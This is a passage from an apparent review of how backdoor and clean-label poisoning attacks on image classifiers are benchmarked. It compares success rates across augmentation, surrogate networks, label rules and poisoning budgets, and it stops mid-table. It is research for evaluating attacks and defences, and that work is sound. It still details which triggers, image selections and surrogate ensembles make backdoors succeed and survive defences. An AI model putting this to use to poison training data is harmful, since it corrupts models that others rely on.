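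Victims commonly use data augmentation, training on randomly flipped and cropped copies of the images. None of the four baselines included it. When Schwarzschild and colleagues added it, the success rate of Label-Consistent fell from 86% to 1% and that of Hidden Trigger from 69% to 11%.

The Hidden Trigger result isolates the effect of augmentation fairly well, because the baseline already used the same optimiser and normalised its images. Augmentation also raised the network's accuracy on clean test images from 77.4% to 84.3%. A baseline trained without it is therefore easier to attack and less realistic.

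The 1% score for the Label-Consistent attack applies to a one-corner version of the trigger and should not be cited as evidence that augmentation defeats the attack in general. Schwarzschild and colleagues put a single 3 × 3 patch in the lower right corner, where a flip moves it to the other side and a crop can remove it. Turner and colleagues had already found this weakness and fixed it by placing the pattern in all four corners. In their test with "frog" as the target class, augmentation made the one-corner trigger essentially useless but improved the four-corner one. They suspect that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the trigger.

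The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that networks trained with SGD, the usual choice for image classifiers, are significantly harder to poison than those trained with Adam. They compared the two optimisers directly only for the triggerless attacks, with mixed results. With augmentation, Convex Polytope did much worse under SGD, scoring 12% against 37% under Adam. (The 12% comes from the appendix; the main text gives 19.09%.) Feature Collision did slightly better under SGD, scoring 51% against 42%, but the difference is only a little larger than its standard error, and the learning rate changed along with the optimiser. They did not run a comparable test for the backdoor attacks, so those attacks' low scores with augmentation and SGD shouldn't be attributed to SGD.

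### Which layers the victim trains

*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* found that Hidden Trigger weakens when the victim retrains more layers. Saha and colleagues computed the collision at conv5, AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and then retrained either the final layer alone or all three fully connected layers, starting those layers from random weights.

The classifiers in this test had only two classes, so every patched source image they misclassified went to the target class. This happened to 49.6% of the patched images when one layer was new and 35.4% when three were. Saha and colleagues had expected this drop, but it was smaller than the spread over the ten class pairs, which was 16 to 18 points. The choice of collision layer also lowered the rate, which was 56.3% when the collision was at the usual layer, fc7, and only the final layer was retrained.

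This was still a mild test, because conv5 and the layers below it stayed frozen. The poisoned images kept the features the attacker had given them, and only the layers above conv5 were trained on those features. When the victim trains from scratch, none of the surrogate's weights remain.

In the original fine-tuning experiments, the fine-tuning data overlapped with the pretraining data, so the network had already seen most of the images. Schwarzschild and colleagues instead used a ResNet-18 pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs whose classes differ from those in CIFAR-10, and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10. Hidden Trigger's success rate fell from 69% to 25%, and they conclude that such attacks may work less well in realistic transfer learning.

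But this test also replaced AlexNet with ResNet-18. On ResNet-18, adding the new pretraining data raised Hidden Trigger's score from 18% to 25% and Feature Collision's from 4% to 16%, so the change of network is enough to account for the loss in these two attacks. Label-Consistent dropped to 2%, but it had moved from training from scratch to fine-tuning, so the new data may not be the cause of its drop either.

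### Training from scratch

Souri and colleagues compared their attack with both older attacks on networks trained from scratch. They used CIFAR-10, the same randomly chosen class pairs for every attack, 1% poisoned images and a bound of 16/255. They measured ASR on 1,000 patched source images.

| ASR (%) | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Trigger | 3.50 | 3.76 | 5.02 |
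| Label-Consistent | 2.78 | 3.50 | 4.70 |
| Sleeper Agent | 78.84 | 75.96 | 86.60 |

The older attacks barely worked. A clean ResNet-18 in the experiments misclassified about 8% of test images. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, the network would assign slightly under 1% of one class's images to any given other class without an attack.

Hidden Trigger's low scores are unsurprising given its design, which assumes a frozen feature extractor. They are weak evidence of how well the attack works in the setting Saha and colleagues meant it for.

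The Label-Consistent attack is harder to explain this way, because Turner and colleagues designed it for training from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues also measured 80% for it on ResNet-18, again trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with 500 poisoned images and a bound of 16/255. Augmentation most likely explains the gap. Souri and colleagues trained with random flips and crops, and took their implementation of the attack from Schwarzschild and colleagues, who got 1% when they added augmentation. The two studies score success differently, so their results aren't directly comparable, but a one-corner trigger would produce both low results. The attack may be failing because of where the trigger sits, though a reader who sees only the 2.78% might conclude that it fails against networks trained from scratch.

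Training the whole network probably helped the wrong-label version of the attack reach the 99.8% reported in the ISSBA appendix. Souri and colleagues found that it almost completely stops the clean-label version from working, since that version's feature collision depends on the early layers staying unchanged. Although the experiments used different data and numbers of poisoned images, the same change in training seems to have opposite effects on the two versions.

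### When the surrogate doesn't match the victim

Sleeper Agent works well against victims trained from scratch, but mostly when the attacker prepares the poison on the victim's architecture. In its main test on CIFAR-10, ASR was 85.27% with ResNet-18 as both surrogate and victim, although the two networks started from different random weights. The same poison reached only 29.10% on MobileNetV2 and 31.96% on VGG11. (The average printed beside these two figures is 29.86%, but their mean is 30.53%.) When the attacker prepared the poison on MobileNetV2 or VGG11 for a victim with the same architecture, ASR was 72.92% and 75.15%, respectively. These two networks are therefore not especially hard to poison, and most of the drop in ASR comes from the mismatch between surrogate and victim.

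The loss also depends on the direction of the move. Poison made on VGG11 scored 57.47% on ResNet-18, while poison made on ResNet-18 scored 31.96% on VGG11. A single transfer score is therefore a poor guide to how well an attack transfers in general.

An attacker can recover much of the loss by preparing the poison on several networks at once. The next table gives the results for surrogate groups that Souri and colleagues used without retraining.

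| Surrogates | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | VGG11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two MobileNetV2 and two ResNet-34 | 70.30% | – | 46.48% |
| Four networks, victim's architecture excluded | 63.11% | 42.40% | 55.28% |
| Six networks, victim's architecture included | 68.46% | 67.28% | 85.37% |

Without retraining, Sleeper Agent scored 63.49% on a ResNet-18 victim with a single ResNet-18 surrogate, and 63.11% with four surrogates of other architectures. Someone comparing it with another attack on an unknown victim could report about 30% or more than 50%, depending on how many surrogates the attacker gets. Either figure fairly describes some attacker, but the comparison is misleading if one attack has four surrogates and the other has one.

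### Changing the data and the resolution

The data can matter as much as the network. In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao and colleagues ran the Label-Consistent attack on five image or video datasets before introducing their own attack. They poisoned 30% of the target class each time, with a trigger covering 1% of the picture.

| Data | Classes | Type | Network | ASR (%) |
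|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Small images | ResNet-50 | 78.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Small images | ResNet-50 | 43.7 |
| Part of VOC2012 | 10 | Large images | ResNet-50 | 25.2 |
| Part of UCF-101 | 10 | Video, low resolution | I3D | 47.2 |
| UCF-101 | 101 | Video, high resolution | I3D | 1.1 |

On the full video set, the attack did no better than guessing among 101 classes. Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to resolution, video and the combination of many classes with few examples each. The overall pattern supports them, but the individual causes are harder to separate. The CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 tests used the same network, image size and number of training images, but poisoning 30% of the target class meant 1,500 images in CIFAR-10 and only 150 in CIFAR-100, so the attacker had a tenth as many poisoned images in CIFAR-100. The image and video tests differ in their networks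 as well as their data. Each score is for a single target class, the first in alphabetical order, and Turner and colleagues' own results varied considerably from class to class.

The 25.2% result matters most for adaptations to ImageNet, because the VOC2012 pictures in this test were 224 × 224 pixels, the size Li and colleagues used for ImageNet. The VOC2012 subset also had as few classes as CIFAR-10. A high score on CIFAR-10 therefore does not guarantee that a clean-label baseline will work on larger photographs, even with the same network.

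Sleeper Agent also scored lower on ImageNet, with 44.00% on ResNet-18. The attacker's budget was about the same as on CIFAR-10 when counted in images (about 500), but smaller as a share of the training set (0.05% instead of 1%).

### Moving attacks to vision transformers

Nearly all the networks so far are convolutional, meaning they slide small filters across a picture. A vision transformer instead cuts the picture into tiles and learns how the information in different tiles is related. *FFCBA* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how well a clean-label attack transfers between the two designs.

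The attack by Yin and colleagues plants a separate backdoor for every class. An autoencoder, a network that turns one picture into another of the same size, takes an image and a class and returns faint noise for that image. The attacker trains the autoencoder against a surrogate model so that the noise gives an image strong features of the chosen class. In the FSBA version, the autoencoder learns the noise for each class only from images of that class. In FMBA, it first learns from images of all the other classes, by moving their features into the target class's cluster. Yin and colleagues expected FMBA to transfer better because its training images are more varied.

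| Surrogate | Victim | Data | FSBA ASR (%) | FMBA ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 99.75 | 99.93 |
| ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-10 | 74.14 | 99.88 |
| ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet100 | 99.12 | 99.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 | ImageNet100 | 99.52 | 99.84 |
| ViT-B/16 | ResNet-18 | ImageNet100 | 74.10 | 99.30 |
| ViT-B/16 | DenseNet-121 | ImageNet100 | 62.08 | 99.26 |

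FMBA lost almost nothing when moved between networks in any direction. On CIFAR-10, FSBA lost about 25 points when moved from ResNet-18 to ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer, but it lost almost none on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The drop from a mismatched surrogate therefore depends on the data as well as on the two architectures.

Part of FMBA's success doesn't depend on a backdoor. When Yin and colleagues tested noise made with a ResNet-18 surrogate on clean ImageNet100 networks, VGG19 assigned 29.72% of images to the chosen class and DenseNet-121 assigned 27.28%. These rates are far below those on poisoned networks, as they point out. But an attack whose trigger already fools clean networks has an advantage in transfer tests over one that uses an arbitrary patch.

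Yin and colleagues ran their three baselines, all dirty-label attacks with several target classes, only on ResNet-18 and VGG19. They also tested the new attack on a transformer, but did not re-tune or test the baselines on it. Their results show that the new attack can be moved to a transformer, but not that it moves better than the older ones.

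## Changing the label rule

Changing the labels of the poisoned images can move an attack's ASR by more than 80 points, even with the same network, trigger and number of poisoned images. To turn a dirty-label attack into a clean-label one, researchers add the trigger only to images of the target class and leave the labels unchanged. To do the reverse, they add the trigger to images of other classes and relabel them as the target.

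### Why correct labels weaken a trigger

Suppose a network decides whether an image shows a bird by adding two pieces of evidence, $r$ from the image's real features and $b$ from the trigger, and turning the sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r+b)}}.$$

For a training image with the label "bird", the usual loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to $b$ is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial b} = -(1-p).$$

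Each training step therefore raises $b$ in proportion to $1-p$, the probability that the network still gives to answers other than "bird".

A stamped ship with the wrong label "bird" has real features that count against the label, say $r=-4$. Before the network has learned the trigger, $b=0$, so $1-p$ is about 0.98. For a correctly labelled stamped bird with $r=+4$, $1-p$ is about 0.02. The ship therefore pushes the network towards the trigger roughly 55 times as hard.

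Wrong labels also train the network to do what the attacker wants at test time. To make a ship pass as a bird, the trigger has to outweigh the ship's real features, so $b$ must exceed 4. With wrong labels, the network misclassifies the mislabeled training images until $b$ exceeds 4. With correct labels, the trigger and the real features always indicate the same class during training, so the network can fit every image with $b$ close to zero.

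Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly. They also learn the real features and the trigger at the same time, so training reinforces a trigger more strongly early on, before $r$ has grown. But the model predicts that a clean-label attack will work better on images whose real features are poor evidence for their label, and that prediction has good support.

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks*, converted BadNets and Blended to clean labels on CIFAR-10 and poisoned 500 images, a tenth of the target class. They varied only which images they poisoned. One selection method counts how often a network "forgets" an image during a preliminary training run, meaning that it classifies the image correctly and later misclassifies it. Their own method also considers which wrong classes the network chose.

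| How the attacker picks the 500 images | BadNets ASR (%) | Blended ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 37.24 | 53.41 |
| By training loss | 52.71 | 59.43 |
| By forgetting | 71.74 | 71.05 |
| By forgetting and wrong classes (best of four versions) | 82.13 | 84.88 |

Choosing harder images more than doubled the ASR of BadNets, while benign accuracy stayed between 94% and 95%. However, to find the hard images, the attacker must first train a network on the data. A BadNets baseline with selected images therefore assumes a better-informed attacker than one with random images, although both might appear in a table as "clean-label BadNets".

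The Label-Consistent attack distorts images to make them harder to learn from, but this has a limited effect. In *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger*, Zhu, Li and colleagues added adversarial noise to every training image in a 100-class subset of ImageNet. With the noise bounded at 16/255, ResNet-18 still classified 64.8% of ordinary test images correctly, down from 79.8% without the noise, so the images' real features had remained useful.

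For some years the evidence for this competition between trigger and real features was limited. Koffas, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Backdoor Attacks in Various Domains*, found the explanation reasonable but noted that it rested on only one experiment, with CIFAR-10. They compared dirty-label and clean-label attacks on other data, including text and sound, and concluded that a clean-label attack may need a high poisoning rate to reach a high ASR. They also found that with a more effective trigger, the attack can work without a higher rate. In the model above, such a trigger would start with a larger $b$.

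### The largest share a clean-label attacker can poison

Correct labels also limit how many images an attacker can use. Suppose a training set has $N$ images in $K$ classes of equal size, so that the target class has $N/K$ images. An attacker who may not change labels has to take all the poisoned images from that class. If the attacker alters a share $q$ of it, the poisoning rate is

$$\rho = \frac{q \cdot N/K}{N} = \frac{q}{K} \le \frac{1}{K}.$$

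Clean-label attacks can poison at most 10% of the training set on CIFAR-10, 1% on a dataset with 100 classes and 0.5% on one with 200 classes, so no clean-label attack could match the 10% poisoning rate of the 200-class ISSBA experiments.

The cap assumes that the attacker alters existing images and has one target class. If the classes differ in size, the cap is the target class's share of the data. An attacker who adds images has no fixed limit, but in ISSBA's case they would need about 11,100 new, correctly labelled pictures of the target class to make up 10% of the enlarged set. An attack that targets every class at once, such as Yin and colleagues', can poison images from every class, so the cap doesn't restrict it.

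Most attackers would want to use a rate below 1/K, because poisoning the whole target class leaves the network no normal examples of it and may lower accuracy on that class. Researchers usually stay well below this cap. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu and Koffas, 2025) uses a default rate of 5% for all attacks in its comparison, but 0.25% for its own clean-label attack, Grond, on a 200-class ImageNet subset. With 1,300 images per class, 0.25% is 650 images, or half the target class. The default rate would require 13,000 images, ten times as many as the class contains.

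The cap also makes equal poisoning rates misleading across data sets. A rate of 0.5% amounts to 5% of the target class in CIFAR-10 but 50% in CIFAR-100. When Wu, Sun and colleagues raised the rate in CIFAR-100 from 0.2% to 0.5%, the poisoned share of the target class rose from 20% to 50%, and the ASR of clean-label BadNets with random images rose from 7.49% to 51.49%.

### BadNets and Blended with wrong and correct labels

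The most direct way to measure the effect of the label rule is to run the same attack under each rule with the same number of poisoned images. In *NARCISSUS*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) did this for BadNets and Blended while testing their own clean-label attack. They trained ResNet-18 on three data sets, including PubFig (celebrity faces in 83 classes) and Tiny-ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), and averaged three runs, drawing new images to poison each time.

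| ASR (%) | CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images | PubFig, 3 poisoned images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, wrong labels | 88.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| BadNets, correct labels | 2.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Blended, wrong labels | 77.99 | 30.17 | 0.47 |
| Blended, correct labels | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.52 |

On CIFAR-10, using correct labels lowered the attack success rate by 85.5 points for BadNets and 76.6 for Blended. Both rates fell close to the 0.44% that Zeng and colleagues list for a network trained on clean data. The number of poisoned images, the network, the training and the trigger stayed the same, so the label rule is the only plausible cause. Changing the rule also puts the trigger on birds instead of on other classes, but no experiment could separate the two changes.

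Such a test is uninformative when both versions of an attack fail, as they did for both attacks in the Tiny-ImageNet column. The small differences between versions there are not evidence about the effect of labels. A researcher who ran only the clean-label versions would have seen ASRs below 1% and might have blamed the correct labels, although wrong labels did no better with 50 images.

Even on CIFAR-10, the 85-point drop for BadNets with correct labels was measured with 25 images of one target class and can't be applied to larger budgets. With 500 images, Wu, Sun and colleagues measured 37.24% for clean-label BadNets and 53.41% for clean-label Blended. A dirty-label attack that already scores 88% with 25 images can gain at most 12 points from more images, so the gap between the two versions should shrink as the budget grows.

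The two papers seem to disagree about how quickly the gap closes. Zeng and colleagues write that a simple clean-label conversion is ineffective on CIFAR-10 unless the attacker poisons an extreme share of the target class, such as 70%. That would be 3,500 images, seven times as many as Wu, Sun and colleagues used to get their moderate scores. The disagreement may come from the triggers. Wu, Sun and colleagues report that BadNets patches alternating between black and white work much better than patches of a single colour, so the choice of pattern can determine whether a converted baseline looks weak or completely ineffective.

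### ISSBA and WaNet with correct labels

Zhu and colleagues converted ISSBA and WaNet, two attacks with less conspicuous triggers. ISSBA had scored 99.5% in its original setting. WaNet warps each image slightly. The researchers used 100 ImageNet classes with 500 training images each and poisoned 80% of the target class, or 400 of the 50,000 images.

On ResNet-18, clean-label ISSBA reached an ASR of 0.90% and clean-label WaNet 0.96%. On VGG-16, they reached 0.90% and 2.16%, respectively. Random guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so these attacks had essentially no effect.

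ISSBA's drop from 99.5% to 0.90% may not be due to correct labels alone, because the number of poisoned images also fell, from 10,000 out of 100,000 to 400 out of 50,000. Running ISSBA with wrong labels on 400 images, in the same set-up as the clean-label version, would separate the two explanations. Zhu and colleagues did this for their main comparison, giving the dirty-label attacks as many poisoned images as the clean-label ones.

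| ASR on ImageNet subset (%) | WaNet, ResNet-18 | WaNet, VGG-16 | ISSBA, ResNet-18 | ISSBA, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels, 400 images | 40.82 | 76.42 | 1.78 | 1.46 |
| Correct labels, 400 images | 0.96 | 2.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The label rule clearly matters for WaNet. With the same number of images, using correct labels lowered its success rate by 40 points on ResNet-18 and 74 on VGG-16. ISSBA had already failed under its original label rule, so almost all of its fall from 99.5% must have another cause, most likely the smaller number of poisoned images.

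The number of poisoned images isn't the only possible explanation, because the new set-up also used different classes and smaller pictures (128 × 128 pixels instead of 224 × 224). Confirming that the count is responsible would require running dirty-label ISSBA at 10% in the new set-up. Zhu and colleagues plotted ASR against the poisoning rate to compare image-specific triggers with fixed ones. They report that fixed triggers had a higher ASR at every rate, by more than 30 points at low rates such as 1%. If the gap is widest at low rates, ISSBA presumably catches up as the number of poisoned images grows, which fits the count explanation. The curves don't show the effect of correct labels, since they don't compare the two label rules.

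Labels might still matter a great deal to ISSBA at a poisoning rate where the dirty-label version works, but the 1/K cap makes this impossible to test in the original 200-class setting. A dataset with fewer, larger classes would allow the test. With ten equal classes, for instance, an attacker could reach a 10% poisoning rate by poisoning the entire target class.

Zhu and colleagues also varied the strength of each trigger, and their results for strength 0 are identical to their main clean-label results on ResNet-18, to the second decimal of both BA and ASR. Taken literally, strength 0 would mean no trigger, but the 0 may stand for the default setting. The conclusion holds either way, because at the next strength up WaNet scored 1.44% and ISSBA 0.94%.

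At higher strengths, WaNet reached 60.02% at strength 2, but the images were visibly distorted. ISSBA still reached only 1.48% with its noise amplified eightfold. A strong enough warp can therefore overcome correct labels, while ISSBA has some additional problem.

### The explanation and its theorem

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for the failures. The first is that the trigger competes with real features, as in any clean-label attack. This competition was probably severe here, since their ImageNet networks had been pretrained on the full ImageNet collection and could recognise the real features from the start. The second, which they support with a theorem, is that a trigger that differs from image to image is harder to learn than a fixed one.

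The theorem replaces the network with a kernel regression, which classifies a new image by a vote among the training images, weighted by similarity. Let $k(u,v)=e^{-\gamma\lVert u-v\rVert^2}$ be the similarity of two images, $x_i$ the clean training images and $x'_j$ the poisoned ones, all of which have the target label. The confidence that an image $x$ belongs to the target class is then

$$\phi(x) = \frac{\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{target}} k(x,x_i) + \sum_j k(x,x'_j)}{\sum_i k(x,x_i) + \sum_j k(x,x'_j)}.$$

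The attacker wants the poisoned images to have a large say in this vote, so a triggered test image has to be close to them. With a fixed trigger $t$, the distance between a triggered test image and a poisoned training image is

$$\lVert (x+t)-(x_j+t)\rVert = \lVert x-x_j\rVert,$$

because the trigger cancels. With image-specific triggers $t_x$ and $t_j$, the distance is $\lVert (x-x_j)+(t_x-t_j)\rVert$. The difference between the triggers tends to push the images further apart, which weakens the poisoned votes. The theorem states that expected confidence in the target class is at least as high with a fixed trigger as with image-specific ones.

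Its assumptions are restrictive. The images must be independent draws from a uniform distribution, which photographs are not. The triggers must be additive, which fits ISSBA's noise but not WaNet's warping. Both attacks must also poison the same images. The last step of the proof also requires $(t_x-t_j)\cdot(x-x_j)$ to be non-negative, which the assumptions don't guarantee for every pair of images. The result may still hold on average, and the experiments with fixed triggers agree with it.

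The theorem compares fixed and image-specific triggers under the same label rule. It helps explain why ISSBA fails with 400 images whatever their labels, but it can't explain WaNet's drop from 40.82% to 0.96%, where only the labels changed.

Attacks designed for clean labels also scored low in this set-up. On ResNet-18, Zhu and colleagues measured 0.82% for the Label-Consistent attack and 19.06% for an image version of Zhao and colleagues' video attack. A low score for a converted attack is therefore weak evidence that the conversion caused it.

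### Moving from correct labels to wrong ones

The opposite adaptation, to wrong labels, can greatly inflate an attack's score. In the ISSBA appendix, Zhao and colleagues' attack scored 99.9% on ResNet-18 and ImageNet with wrong labels, 81 points above the 19.06%. Some of that difference must come from the number of poisoned images and the form of the trigger, which Zhu and colleagues kept within 4/255. But wrong labels also removed the cap on the number of poisoned images, so the change of rule helped the attack both through the labels themselves and by allowing more images to be poisoned.

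Grond allows a cleaner comparison, because Xu and Koffas ran it with both kinds of label at the same poisoning rates. Its trigger is a single faint noise pattern, computed on a surrogate model to push any image towards the target class. The attacker also trains the network before giving it to the victim. After each pass through the data, the attacker looks for neurons that respond unusually strongly to small changes in their input and replaces their weights with the layer's average. This spreads the backdoor over many neurons, which makes it harder to remove.

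In this threat model, the user never sees the training images, so correct labels aren't needed to get past a human check, their usual purpose. Any benefit from correct labels has to appear in the finished network. Xu and Koffas looked for such a benefit by applying two defences to ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10. CLP removes channels that are unusually sensitive to their input. FT-SAM briefly retrains the network on a few clean images in a way that shrinks unusually large weights.

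| Poisoning rate | Labels | BA (%) | ASR, no defence (%) | ASR after CLP (%) | ASR after FT-SAM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Correct | 93.43 | 98.04 | 87.89 | 80.07 |
| 5% | Wrong | 91.60 | 100 | 100 | 0.00 |
| 1% | Correct | 94.26 | 93.51 | 87.56 | 79.17 |
| 1% | Wrong | 93.64 | 100 | 40.83 | 46.97 |
| 0.5% | Correct | 94.36 | 92.91 | 86.82 | 76.92 |
| 0.5% | Wrong | 94.35 | 100 | 97.03 | 99.04 |

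Without a defence, the wrong-label version has an ASR of 100% at every poisoning rate. At a rate of 5%, FT-SAM removes the wrong-label backdoor completely, while the clean-label version keeps an ASR of 80.07%. Wrong labels also lower benign accuracy by 1.8 points at that rate. A table with only the undefended ASR would rank the two versions in the wrong order for anyone who expects the user to apply FT-SAM.

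Xu and Koffas conclude that dirty-label Grond is less robust, and suggest that the wrong labels blur the connection between images and their true classes. Their results only partly support this. The dirty-label version did worse than the clean-label one in three of the six comparisons (FT-SAM at 5% and both defences at 1%) and better in the other three (CLP at 5% and both defences at 0.5%). As the rate fell, its ASR after CLP dropped from 100% to 40.83%, then rose to 97.03%. The labels can't easily explain that swing, which may reflect chance in training. The clean-label scores varied much less, from 76.92% to 87.89%. In these tests, wrong labels made the outcome of a defence less predictable, and sometimes far worse for the attacker.

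Wrong labels raised Grond's undefended ASR by only 2 to 7 points, whereas BadNets gained 85.5 points from them in tests by Zeng and colleagues. Grond depended less on wrong labels because it had more poisoned images and its trigger already looks like the target class to a network. The same kind of trigger helped the attack by Zeng and colleagues reach 97.36% ASR on CIFAR-10 with 25 correctly labelled images. Relaxing the label rule for every attack therefore favours some much more than others.

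Another experiment by Xu and Koffas suggests that a trigger's resemblance to the target class doesn't always help. They pasted a small picture of a car on correctly labelled images as the trigger. ASR was 94.42% when the target class was "airplane" but only 74.64% when it was "automobile". With wrong labels, ASR reached 100% for both classes. The trigger may add nothing useful for classifying a photograph of a car, while it stands out on a photograph of an aeroplane. The experiment compared only two target classes, though, and the difference may have other causes.

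### What recent papers treat as a fair comparison

Papers that introduce clean-label attacks have to decide what to do with dirty-label baselines, and they have made quite different choices.

| Source | Label rule for the older attacks | Number of poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | BadNets and Blended in both versions; others keep correct labels | Equal |
| Zhu and colleagues | WaNet and ISSBA in both versions; others keep correct labels | Equal |
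| Wu, Sun and colleagues | BadNets and Blended converted to correct labels | Equal |
| *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* | BadNets converted; others keep correct labels | 20% of the target class |
| Yin and colleagues | Wrong labels kept | 0.4% for the new attack; 0.62%, 10% and 20% for the older ones |
| Xu and Koffas | Each attack keeps its own rule | 5% by default; also lower rates for the new attack |

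Yin and colleagues let their baselines use wrong labels because they found no clean-label attack that handles several target classes. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the dirty-label baselines Marksman and Universal Backdoor scored 99.64% and 99.32%, within one percentage point of both versions of the new attack. These differences are too small to rank the attacks, but the new attack had the harder label rule and the lowest poisoning rate, so matching the baselines is good evidence that it works. If it had lost, readers couldn't have told whether the attack itself or the unequal conditions caused the loss.

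They also left out two single-target clean-label attacks, COMBAT and the one by Zeng and colleagues. They had tried extending both to several targets by generating triggers from different random seeds, which gave average ASRs of 15.3% and 11.13%. These extensions were adapted baselines too, and very simple ones. The low scores show that changing the seed isn't enough, but a more careful extension might have done better.

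Converting the baseline makes the label rule equal but creates the opposite problem, because the converted baseline may barely work. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang and colleagues poison synthetic images that a victim adds to a small training set, and they compare this attack with a clean-label version of BadNets. On a version of CIFAR-10 with only 100 images per class, their attack scored 98.27% and BadNets 8.44%. When they added synthetic images for BadNets too, it reached 12.51%. Guessing among ten classes would give 10%, so BadNets hardly worked in either case.

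The table has no dirty-label BadNets, so readers can't tell how much of the low score comes from converting the attack to clean labels. Without synthetic images, BadNets had 20 poisoned pictures in a training set of 1,000, and the dirty-label version might also have done poorly, as it did on Tiny-ImageNet. The comparison shows that stamping a patch on correctly labelled images is a poor substitute for the new attack in this setting. It is weaker evidence that the new attack improves on BadNets as Gu and colleagues designed it, because it didn't include that version.

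Wu, Sun and colleagues avoid much of this problem by asking a narrower question. They convert BadNets and Blended to clean-label attacks once, then compare ways of selecting images for the same converted attack. Neither side of each comparison uses wrong labels, so the 45-point gain for BadNets can't come from the conversion. Their comparison doesn't require clean-label BadNets to be a fair stand-in for the original, and the result doesn't show whether it is.

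Zeng and colleagues judge fairness mainly by what the attacker knows. They call it unfair to compare their attack with Hidden Trigger, Sleeper Agent and Label-Consistent, although all of them keep correct labels. Their reason is that those attackers need images from other classes, while theirs needs only images from the target class and some unrelated pictures. They exempt only the two converted attacks from this objection. By that standard, the dirty-label originals have an advantage besides the labels, since an attacker needs a picture of a ship to relabel it as a bird.

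## Matching the attacker's budget

Researchers who compare attacks often say that each one had the same budget, usually meaning the same poisoning rate. A budget can also be the number of poisoned images, the share of the target class that is poisoned, the largest pixel change in the training images, the largest pixel change at test time, the size of a patch, or the data and computing time an attacker needs for preparation. No comparison can hold all seven equal, because the first three scale differently from one data set to the next, a small patch and whole-image noise can't match in both strength and area, and some attackers must first train a network while others only add a fixed pattern to images.

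### Counting the poisoned images

When classes are equal in size, the poisoned share of the target class is the poisoning rate times the number of classes. CIFAR-10 has 10 classes, and the ImageNet subset in the ISSBA experiments has 200. A common budget on CIFAR-10 is 500 of the 50,000 training images, and there are three ways to carry it over to the subset's 100,000 images.

| Budget | Images | Share of training set | Share of target class |
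|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 500 | 1% | 10% |
| ImageNet subset, same number of images | 500 | 0.5% | 100% |
| ImageNet subset, same share of training set | 1,000 | 1% | 200% |
| ImageNet subset, same share of target class | 50 | 0.05% | 10% |

Depending on how the budget is defined, the same attacker can poison 50, 500 or 1,000 images. A clean-label attacker can't poison 1,000, because the target class has only 500 images.

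Converting budgets to a share of the target class also changes how some published results compare. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that its new attack reached an ASR of 93% on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned, and 92% on CIFAR-100 with 0.8% poisoned. The CIFAR-100 budget is slightly smaller as a share of the training set, but it is 80% of the target class, compared with 10% on CIFAR-10.

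An attack's success can depend on which classes the poisoned images come from, even when their number stays the same. In *Sleeper Agent*, 500 poisoned images gave an ASR of 85.27% when they all came from the target class and 41.90% when the attacker chose them from every class. With 1,500 images chosen from every class, the ASR rose only to 66.51%.

Of the three counts, the share of the target class is perhaps the easiest to relate to a real attacker. Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class name and counted how many of the first 100 results came from the same source. The largest source supplied 5 to 14 images, depending on the class. Someone who controlled that source could poison about 5% to 14% of a class collected this way.

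### Why a fixed percentage isn't a fixed budget

Schwarzschild and colleagues kept the poisoning rate at 1% while enlarging the training set from 500 to 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. They left each attack's other settings the same as in its re-created baseline.

| Training images | Poisoned images | Label-Consistent (%) | Hidden Trigger (%) | Feature Collision (%) | Convex Polytope (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
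| 500 | 5 | 6 | 26 | 46 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 55 | 72 | 82 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 4 | 56 | 76 | 76 |
| 30,000 | 300 | 30 | 59 | 72 | 55 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 68 | 62 | 80 | 43 |
| 50,000 | 500 | 92 | 53 | 78 | 26 |

Hidden Trigger led Label-Consistent by 52 points with 20,000 training images but trailed it by 39 with 50,000. Someone who reported only "1% poisoned" could have obtained either ranking. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore argue that fixing the percentage doesn't make attacks comparable across data sets of different sizes.

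The experiment supports that argument, but it doesn't show what should replace the percentage. The number of poisoned images and the size of the training set grew together, so either could have caused the changes. When Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the test with one shared fine-tuning setting, neither backdoor attack had a success rate above 10% at any size, which is too low to reveal a trend. Convex Polytope again did worse on large training sets, and its success rate fell from 33% with 25 poisoned images to 4% with 500.

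### The number of images and the size of the change

Souri and colleagues varied the number of poisoned images and the perturbation bound separately, using Sleeper Agent against ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Poisoned images, at 16/255 | ASR (%) | Bound, with 500 images | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 24.71 | 8/255 | 37.32 |
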